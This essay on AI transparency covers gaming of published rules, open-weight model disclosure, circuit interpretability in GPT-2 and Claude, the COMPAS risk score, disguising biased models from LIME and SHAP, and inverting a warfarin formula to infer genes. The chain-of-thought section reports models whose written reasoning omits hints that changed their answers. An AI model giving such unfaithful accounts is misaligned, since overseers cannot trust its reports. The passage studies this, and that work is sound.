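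Weller also lists loss of privacy and gaming. Loss of privacy is a problem for public medical models such as the immunotherapy score LORIS. Gaming happens when people exploit a rule once they know it. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) gives an example. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school very well, but schools cannot use it for admissions because parents who knew about it would buy books.

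Suppose a school predicts each applicant's exam mark as 40 + 0.1 × (books at home) and admits everyone with a predicted mark of at least 60. (The numbers are invented.) A child with 200 books gets in, but a child with 80 has a predicted mark of 48 and does not. When the school publishes the formula, the second child's parents buy 120 used books at a dollar each, and the predicted mark rises to 60, although the child knows no more than before. If every family gets to 200 books this way, every applicant passes and the formula no longer helps the school choose between them. If the school responds by raising the threshold, the places go to the families who can buy the most books.

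Akyol and colleagues define the "price of transparency" as the designer's error when people know the rule and respond to it, divided by the error when they do not. In their model, the school knows how much parents tend to exaggerate and corrects for this as well as it can, but some error remains. Their formulas give a price of about 1.5 if the school sorts applicants into two groups and the exaggeration varies as much as children's ability does, but independently of it.

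Gaming is a problem only where people can change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. A patient who improves a published heart-risk score by lowering their blood pressure has done what the doctor wanted. The school could also show its formula only to an inspector, but parents would then have to trust the inspector's judgement that it was fair.

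## Published language models that are still hard to understand

A language model takes a piece of text and calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. It writes longer answers by adding one token at a time. Some companies sell access to a model and keep its parameters secret, while others publish the parameters in a file that anyone can download and run. These open-weight models are a good test of whether disclosure is enough for understanding, because researchers have had years to study them. They also include capable models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones.

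### What companies publish

An open-weight release normally includes the model's parameters, a description of its architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect) and the code needed to run it. It seldom includes the training data or training code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 kinds of disclosure. Only five publish the parameters of their flagship model. The table shows the share of available points those five earned on three topics, with two closed developers for comparison.

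| Developer and model | Are the parameters public? | Information about the model | How the developer got the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 75% | 92% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | 75% | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | 75% | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | 75% | 17% | 20% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | No | 75% | 58% | 40% |
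| OpenAI, o3 | No | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | | 38% | 31% | 15% |

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each earned their one point in the last column by stating how much data they used. They did not disclose its languages or subject matter, or describe it well enough for anyone to recreate it. Only IBM releases code that outsiders could use to train the model themselves. Writer keeps its parameters secret but disclosed more about the properties of its data than every open developer except IBM, so a company that publishes its parameters is not necessarily open about anything else.

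A published model is harder to understand without its training data. In the pneumonia project, the asthma pattern came from how hospitals had treated the patients, which nobody could have learned from the parameters. None of the 13 companies discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from its training data.

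The average total score was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The fall partly reflects a stricter test, since 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

In 2026, Mozilla also found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as the national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its data and training code.

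The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) called transparency an essential precondition for public accountability and argued that people cannot understand foundation models without it. But disclosure is not sufficient, because open-weight models still take a lot of work to understand after a developer has published everything about the model itself.

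### Why the parameters explain so little

Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has eight billion parameters. Reading them at one per second, day and night, would take about 250 years and teach the reader almost nothing, because very few of the numbers mean anything on their own. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. In the heart formula, the 0.3 applies only to blood pressure, whereas a single weight in a language model might contribute a little to closing brackets, conjugating French verbs and naming rivers.

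Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how rare readable weights are. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a short rule that picks out those places. In a model trained on simple stories, one weight mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted". To count as readable, a weight had to pass a test on new text: restoring it only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25%.

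In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters, 0.4% of the sampled weights reliably passed. Even for those, the rule describes only when the weight matters, not what it contributes.

### How GPT-2 chooses a name

Because single weights are so uninformative, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of components that do a job together. An early success, now mainly of historical interest, concerned GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

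The right answer is "Mary". In 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The model computes a score for each word, much like z in the heart formula, and the right name scored 3.56 points higher on average. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head carries information from earlier words to later ones. At each word, it calculates how much weight to give every earlier word, and then copies something from the words with the most weight. To find the heads that matter, the researchers ran a sentence through the model, replaced one head's output with its output for a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and measured how far the lead shrank. They began with the heads that directly affect the answer, then looked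 for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards. In the order in which the model runs it, the circuit has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads find the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred. Other heads reach the same result by a longer route, through the word that follows the first "John".
2. At the last word, "to", four heads pick up this record and pass it on in a form that reduces the attention later heads give to "John".
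3. Also at "to", three "name mover" heads distribute their attention over the names. Because of the second step, most of it falls on "Mary", and they copy that name to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads. Two of them make the right name less likely, which may keep the model from being overconfident. Eight more are backups. The researchers disabled all three name movers at once to check whether they had overlooked any others. To their surprise, the right name's lead shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. Someone who only switched off the name movers would have wrongly concluded that they hardly mattered.

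To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over sentences about unrelated people. The circuit's 26 heads alone kept 87% of the lead. In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to see whether both got worse by the same amount. They did when the researchers chose heads at random. But a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 points, nearly the entire lead, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The researchers also did not study the MLP layers, which process the information at each word and which the model needs to do the task.

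Still, the circuit let Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. It depends on detecting the repeated name, so repeating both names should make errors more likely. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) returned to the task in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method that traces a separate circuit for each sentence. They found that GPT-2 small uses different mechanisms depending on the order of the names, so the 2022 circuit seems to be a blend of several. They also had a language model describe the signals that pass between heads. Its descriptions beat chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2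 2B, the largest of the three. Three models from different developers cannot establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that larger models are easier to understand.

### What recent methods explain in larger models

Circuit tracing replaces a model's unreadable neurons with "features", units that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to one recognisable concept. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using these features, then graph which features activate which others for a given prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, using 30 million features.

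One of their prompts was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first work out the state and then the capital. The graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, alongside a more direct path. To check, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California instead, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

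Another of their cases is medical, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses whether it amounts to understanding. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and the model had to suggest what else to ask her about. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of a biliary disorder, the main alternative diagnosis. A doctor would probably learn more from this than from a heatmap, because it shows which diagnosis led to the suggestion.

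Such results are still the exception. Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then see only a small fraction of the mechanism. The substitute network is an imperfect copy, and the graph fills the gaps with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also reuses the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so in the GPT-2 example it would not explain why the name movers attend to "Mary", which is most of what Wang and colleagues explained. Each graph covers a single prompt, so the pre-eclampsia graph is weak evidence about how the model would handle another patient.

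Interpreting the graphs used to take a lot of manual work, but now takes much less. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the descriptions and found a group of features in Llama 3.1 8B responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to sort features into labelled groups, and it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. The paper also labelled 1,000 graphs automatically and used a language model to flag the ones a person should examine. Automation lets researchers examine far more prompts, but it cannot recover anything that the substitute network failed to capture.

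OpenAI researchers have tried building models that are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit needs only nine connections to decide whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string.

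The researchers could also use these circuits to predict failures. One model calculated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that findings from sparse models may carry over to others. Individual weights are also more readable in sparse models. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested one of these models, 15% of its nonzero weights passed.

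Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model was as accurate as the alternatives, but sparse language models, which are easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to use this method to build the most capable models or to interpret them fully. Each of the three circuits they studied closely also took a researcher about a day, even for tasks as simple as closing a quotation. They say more capable models might do complex things in ways that have no simple description. If so, even full disclosure would not make those models fully interpretable.

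### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer will not trace a circuit, but they can read the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. This doesn't require access to the parameters or mathematical training. If the written reasoning were reliable, developers could explain their models without disclosing anything about how they work.

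In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

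Circuit tracing revealed a related problem in a mathematical example from *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Claude started from the answer it was supposed to reach and then produced steps leading to it. A reader would naturally assume that Claude had used those steps to find the answer.

The hint experiment needs only black-box access, but it works because the researchers knew what influence to look for. Suppose a model's advice about treatment depends partly on the patient's insurance, while its written reasoning cites only blood tests. A doctor could detect this by changing the insurance, asking again and comparing the answers, but would have no reason to try without already suspecting that insurance mattered. The pneumonia networks presented the same difficulty. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes a way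 to look for such gaps by tracing circuits inside the model for selected parts of the reasoning and comparing them with the text. This again requires access to the model's parameters.

### Who has to see inside

Tracing a circuit requires reading the values inside a model and changing them during a calculation, which nobody can do by sending the model questions. So for language models, though not for the heart formula, the precondition claim seems to be right about interpretation. Functional transparency, Creel's term for knowledge of the algorithm, requires white-box access to these models.

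A model's developer can study it even when its parameters are secret, as Anthropic's staff did when they traced the circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-2's parameters are public, so Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, could study it.

Publishing a model makes it easier to correct mistakes about how it works. Franco and colleagues could revise the account of GPT-2 small because they had the same model. They also traced the Dallas prompt, but in Gemma-2 2B, whose parameters are public. Their Gemma result cannot confirm or refute what Anthropic's researchers found in Claude, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for that.

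An approved auditor could check such findings without a public release. The developer could lend the auditor a copy of the model or let them run experiments on the developer's computers. It is hard to know how often this happens. In the 2025 index, five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks, and only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give anyone specialised access. An evaluator with only black-box access could run the hint experiment but could not trace a circuit.

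Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients, and argues that private disclosure alone cannot earn the public's trust. This is a good reason to publish audit findings and figures on a model's use and harms, but a much weaker reason to publish its parameters, which most of the public could not interpret. A hospital could publish its model's error rates and show the parameters only to an auditor, which would be safer than publishing them if the model had been trained on clinical notes.

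## Explaining COMPAS, a secret risk score, from the outside

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that American courts and parole boards use to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. It is roughly the reverse of an open-weight language model, which is public but hard to interpret. A judge could probably follow the COMPAS calculation, but Northpointe (now equivant), the company that sells the scores, keeps it secret. COMPAS is therefore a good test of whether outsiders can explain a system whose workings are secret.

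### What the company kept secret

Defendants answer a questionnaire, and staff add details from their criminal records, for up to 137 items in all. The software computes a raw score and converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparison with the local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. There is one score for crime in general and another for violent crime. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violent score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce. In slightly tidier notation, it is:

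violent risk = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales, each combining several items. The guide lists the items in each subscale, but not the weights w or how the software combines the items.

According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items in COMPAS describe a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk, though critics often cite the number as a sign that COMPAS is very complex. The violent score uses at most 26 items. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a reply to commentators, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report the company's claim that the model is a logistic regression on a few transformed inputs, the same kind of model as the heart formula. Of Burrell's three sources of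 opacity, secrecy is the main one here.

Defendants do not have full access to COMPAS's variables and logic, although the company says that every agency using it does. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores as advice, but required a written warning that the company had invoked their "proprietary nature" to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett noted that, without this information, the judge understands the score no better than the defence does.

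### Fitting a simple model around one decision

People who cannot read a formula may still be able to experiment with it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a popular way to do this called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME creates many variations on one person's record, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a simple model to the answers, giving most weight to the variations closest to the real record. The simple model is the explanation. LIME chooses it by solving:

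ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here x is the person's record, f is the secret model, and G is a family of simple models, usually weighted sums. L adds up the squared differences between the secret model and a candidate g over all the variations z. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the real record grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on how many inputs g may use. (In the paper, g works on a simplified version of z, such as a list of which words a text contains.)

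Suppose a secret score gives a 30-year-old 5 points out of 10, and an analyst wants to know what age had to do with it. The analyst enters the same person at five ages, with σ set to 5 years. (The scores are invented.)

| Age entered | Secret score | Weight | LIME's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.0 | 0.02 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 7.0 | 0.37 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.2 |
| 35 | 4.0 | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 3.5 | 0.02 | 2.3 |

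The line that minimises L is 5.2 − 0.30 × (age − 30), so the explanation is that each additional year lowers the score by about 0.3 points. The real method uses random variations and changes all the inputs at once. If each prior arrest added half a point, the explanation would include that too.

This explanation holds only near the age of 30. It would give a 60-year-old a score of about −3.6. If the secret score is 3.5, 3.2, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 at ages 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, LIME's explanation for a 50-year-old would subtract only 0.03 points per year of age. Ribeiro and colleagues use the term "local fidelity" for accuracy near the case being explained, and they accept that an explanation can have it without describing the model as a whole.

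SHAP, a related method, divides the credit for a score among the inputs. Suppose a typical defendant scores 4 and this one scores 7. Giving the typical defendant this person's age raises the score to 5, giving them this person's arrests raises it to 4.5, and doing both raises it to 7. Age adds 1 point if it changes first and 2.5 if it changes second, for an average of 1.75. Arrests add 0.5 or 2, for an average of 1.25. The two averages add up to the 3-point difference between the defendants' scores.

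Such methods can find errors. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The model relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers didn't need to read the model's parameters to discover this, which counts against the claim that explanation always requires disclosure.

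LIME has limits even when everyone is honest. If a model's predictions change sharply near the person's record, no straight line will describe them well. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, an explanation that can only point to parts of the picture will miss the reason. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in the fitting process itself.

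LIME also needs black-box access, which the outsiders who studied COMPAS did not have. They had real people's scores and only some of the answers used to calculate them, and they could not enter invented defendants to see what scores they would get.

### What outsiders concluded about COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. It then checked court records to see which defendants scored before trial were arrested again within two years.

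ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the score's errors differed between black and white defendants. Of those who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Of those who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants. By another standard the score looks fairer, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores were arrested again. People disagree about which standard matters, but anyone with the scores and the arrest records can check these figures without knowing the formula. Barenstein (2019) re-examined the data in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* and found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year datasets.

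ProPublica also tried to explain the scores with a logistic regression. The regression used a defendant's race, sex, age group, prior crimes, current charge and later arrests to predict whether they received a medium or high score. Being black multiplied the odds of a higher score by e^0.477, or 1.61. By ProPublica's coefficients, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior crimes and is not arrested again has an 18% chance of a higher score if he is white and a 26% chance if he is black. ProPublica summarised this as black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score.

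This regression is a post-hoc explanation, and it may well be wrong. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, was an early critique of ProPublica's statistics. Rudin and colleagues focus on age, which ProPublica had divided into just three groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). To find out how COMPAS uses age, they looked for the lowest raw score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers, so they should differ only because of age. The lowest scores follow a curve that is steepest for the young, whereas the formula in the guide would put them on a straight line. The general score seems to fall by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

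The shape of the curve matters because the black defendants were younger. Rudin, Wang and Coker's preprint of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) gives median ages of 27 for black defendants and 33 for white ones. Both ages fall in ProPublica's middle group, so its regression treats them as the same. On the reconstructed curve, those six years correspond to a difference of about 0.34 points, and the regression could easily have attributed part of that difference to race.

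The team then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Including race helped very little, reducing the typical error from 0.533 to 0.524 with one method. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

They seem to have shown that ProPublica's explanation was unreliable, but their own is uncertain too. They had none of the 22 answers about education, work and drug use that go into the scores, and those answers may differ by race. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. The gap in error rates doesn't settle the matter. The preprint tested a rule that uses only age, predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The rule still wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, by about ten percentage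 points.

Both sides made mistakes in criticising or describing methods, but only some were easy to correct. The preprint said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published version corrects this to three age groups, which anyone could confirm because ProPublica had published its analysis. When the team pointed out that the age curve contradicted the guide, Northpointe replied that the guide's formula was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. The team had taken the formula literally, and it now seems that the formula was incomplete and that they were right about the curve.

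Northpointe also mentioned that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between the general score and criminal history, which they had struggled to find before. Knowing this one fact improved an explanation that was still partly wrong after years of outside analysis.

### A racist model that looked harmless

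Northpointe may have simply written a careless guide. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, asked what happens if a model's owner wants to deceive people. Using ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants, they built their own model, which labelled black defendants high risk and all others low risk. They then disguised it so that it still classified real defendants by race but did not use race when an explanation method tested it.

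For every defendant in the test set, LIME ranked a meaningless input invented by the researchers as the most important. In one example, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 before the disguise to zero after it. SHAP did somewhat better, but race still dropped from first place for 84% of defendants, and for 67% in a version with two meaningless inputs. The model disguised from SHAP also agreed with the openly racist rule for only 91% of defendants. The researchers also hid discrimination by sex in a model of credit risk.

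A regulator who relied on LIME would have approved the model. But ProPublica's simple method of comparing real people's scores would have exposed it immediately, because the model rated nearly all the black defendants high risk and nearly all the others low risk. The disguise worked because LIME and SHAP test a model largely on invented people. A subtler bias would be harder to see in real scores, especially if it worked through inputs related to both race and crime.

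Slack and colleagues do not accuse any company of doing this. Others have since looked for defences, as in *SHLIME* (2025). But a vendor who knows which test a regulator will run has an advantage, and the regulator may be unable to detect the deception without seeing the model.

### Explaining without opening the box

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), the sociologist Elena Esposito argues that demands to see inside AI systems rest on a misunderstanding of what explanations are. She starts from Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which thoughts never pass from one person to another and listeners build their own understanding from what a speaker says. A puzzled listener asks for an explanation, and the speaker puts the matter another way, without anyone asking to inspect the speaker's neurons. Esposito sees a double standard in requiring machines to reveal their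 inner processes when people only have to give reasons.

On this view, an explanation succeeds if the recipient understands enough to respond, object or ask for more. A judge and a defendant can receive different explanations, and an explanation can use information that the machine did not use. Designers could therefore keep an accurate but opaque model and train a separate system to answer questions about it. Esposito concedes that a successful explanation does not guarantee people will use the model's results well.

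This is a good account of what people want from an explanation, but the comparison with human reasons supports secrecy less than it seems to. The reasons a judge gives for a sentence have to justify it. If they do not, a higher court can overturn the sentence, whatever the judge was actually thinking. When someone offers reasons for a COMPAS score, the score stays the same even if those reasons turn out to be bad.

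The case of Glenn Rodríguez, which Rudin and colleagues describe in the preprint, only partly meets Esposito's standard. After the parole board turned him down, Rodríguez noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form. He understood enough to object, but he could not show that the mistake had affected his score, because he did not know how the software used that answer. He needed either the formula or someone willing to run the software again with the correct answer.

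Such mistakes are probably common. Rudin calculated that if staff mistype 1% of answers, more than half of forms with over 130 items will contain an error. This overstates the problem for the violent score, which uses at most 26 of the items, but by the same calculation about 23% of defendants would still have a mistake in an answer that affects it.

### Why a plausible explanation may not be enough

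Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects post-hoc explanations for decisions like these. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. One that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell which one. Even a close match can mislead. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the rule "high risk because black" could imitate a model fairly well even if the model never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica mistook this kind of match for evidence that COMPAS depends on race, and would call such findings "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

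Rudin proposes using models that people can read. One such model predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check it in seconds and a critic could say exactly what is wrong with it, though Rudin and colleagues don't recommend that courts adopt it. If they are right about the accuracy, keeping COMPAS secret protects the company's income but does little for the courts.

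Rudin goes too far in writing that explanations "must be wrong". The statement "without your three prior arrests, your score would be 4 instead of 7" leaves out almost everything about the model, but it can be exactly true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Her objection is much stronger against an imitation of the whole model, such as ProPublica's regression, when readers take it for a description of the original.

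True but incomplete statements have a different weakness, because someone has to choose which ones to give. Legal scholars who criticised the European Union's draft AI Act made this their main complaint. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders examine the thing itself, from communication, in which the keeper of a secret decides what to tell them. Different methods can produce different reasons for the same decision, and a company can pick the reasons that suit it. If regulators then accept explanations in place of disclosure, the company never has to open the model, and the demand for transparency ends up helping to keep it secret.

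The same scholars argue that journalists, researchers and regulators can read the model for ordinary people and raise the alarm. This is their answer to the usual objection that ordinary people could not read it anyway. The COMPAS case supports them. The formula in the guide was the company's own explanation, and it misled readers who took it at face value. Academics noticed the discrepancy only because ProPublica had released its data.

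### Which explanations outsiders can check

It is possible to explain some things about a secret score, but the access needed depends on the claim.

| Claim about a score | What someone needs in order to check it | What happened with COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| It makes more mistakes about one group | Scores and later outcomes for real people | ProPublica checked it, and others could check ProPublica |
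| This person would score lower without the prior arrests | A way to enter altered records | Defendants had no such access |
| These inputs mattered most | Many queries, and an owner who has not disguised the model | Outsiders could only guess from existing scores |
| It does not use race or stand-ins for race | The formula, and data on how its inputs relate to race | Still disputed |
| The software scored this person correctly | The formula and the person's answers, or a trusted rerun | Rodríguez could not show that an error mattered |

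The first two kinds of claim do not require disclosure of the formula, though they do require some form of access. LIME and SHAP help developers who want to find their own mistakes, as with the religious posts. Their explanations are weak evidence when they come from a company that would lose business if the explanations were unflattering. Somebody independent then has to compare the explanation with the model, and the most reliable way is to check it against the formula. A court-appointed expert could do this without making the formula public, although a defendant might reasonably want more than an expert's assurance, and trade-secret law may limit what a court can order.

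Keeping the formula secret did not protect the defendants' privacy. To study COMPAS from outside, ProPublica compiled and released a database of their criminal histories. The 2018 preprint printed some defendants' real names beside their offences and scores, though the published version used invented names. Rudin and colleagues find it ironic that this information was public while the calculation that affected these people's freedom was secret. Publishing a short list of weights would almost certainly have revealed less about them.

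## A warfarin dosing model used to infer patients' genes

Warfarin is a drug that makes blood clot less easily. Doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes, for example in people with an irregular heartbeat or a replacement heart valve. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, but one patient may need ten times as much as another. Two genes account for a good part of this difference, so researchers have published formulas that calculate a dose from a patient's genes, age, weight and a few other facts.

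A warfarin dosing formula is only a short list of weights, like the one COMPAS's owner keeps secret. But Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) showed in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* that someone who knows a patient's dose can work backwards through the formula to guess one of the patient's genes fairly accurately.

### Why the dose depends on genes

Doctors have traditionally started every patient on the same dose of warfarin, measured how long the patient's blood took to clot, and adjusted the dose over weeks or months until the clotting time settled in the target range. The dose that keeps it there is called the patient's stable dose.

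The more important of the two genes, VKORC1, helps the body recycle vitamin K, which it needs for clotting. Warfarin works by interfering with that recycling. Everyone has two copies of the gene, and each copy is either the common variant G or the less common A, so a patient is G/G, A/G or A/A. According to *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose*, each A lowers the dose a patient needs by 28%. The other gene, CYP2C9, affects how fast the body breaks down warfarin, and its two slower variants lower the dose by 19% and 33% per copy. According to the figures in *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, VKORC1 explains about 27% of the variation in dose between patients. *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9* collects early estimates for CYP2C9 among Europeans, which range from 6% to 19%.

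The best-known formula comes from *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, 2009). The consortium built it from the records of 4,043 patients and tested it on 1,009 others. It is a linear regression on the two genes, age, height, weight, race and whether the patient takes certain other drugs. Among test patients who needed very little warfarin (21 mg a week or less), the formula came within 20% of the right dose for 49%, compared with 33% for a formula that ignored genes. In *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,207 patients from the consortium's data and found that it was still off by an average of 9.2 mg a week.

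The warfarin dosing model is about as transparent as a medical model gets. A journal published the formula, public online calculators use it, and a doctor can read it just as they can read the heart formula.

### Running the formula backwards

Fredrikson and colleagues called their method model inversion. They assumed the attacker knows a patient's stable dose and some basic facts, such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knows how common each value of each input is among patients, and how large the model's errors tend to be. Studies often publish both. The attacker needs only black-box access to the model, so hiding the coefficients behind an online calculator would not prevent the attack.

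The attacker then takes four steps:

1. List every complete patient record that fits the known facts, with one record for each combination of values of the unknown inputs, including the gene.
2. Run each record through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each record a weight, which is larger if the prediction is close to the patient's real dose and if the record's values are common.
4. Add up the weights for each version of the gene and choose the version with the largest total.

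In symbols, the total for a version t of the gene is:

total(t) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_d(x_d)

The sum runs over all records x that fit the known facts and contain t. The patient's real dose is y, the model's prediction for record x is f(x), and π(y, f(x)) is the probability of a real dose of y when the model predicts f(x). Each p is the share of patients with a given value of an input.

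Suppose a life insurer learns that a customer takes 20 mg of warfarin a week. For a man of his age, race, height and weight, the formula predicts 42 mg if he is G/G, 32 mg if he is A/G and 22 mg if he is A/A. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The formula's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg, so the insurer can measure how well each prediction fits his real dose as e^(−d² / 200), where d is the difference between the two doses in mg.

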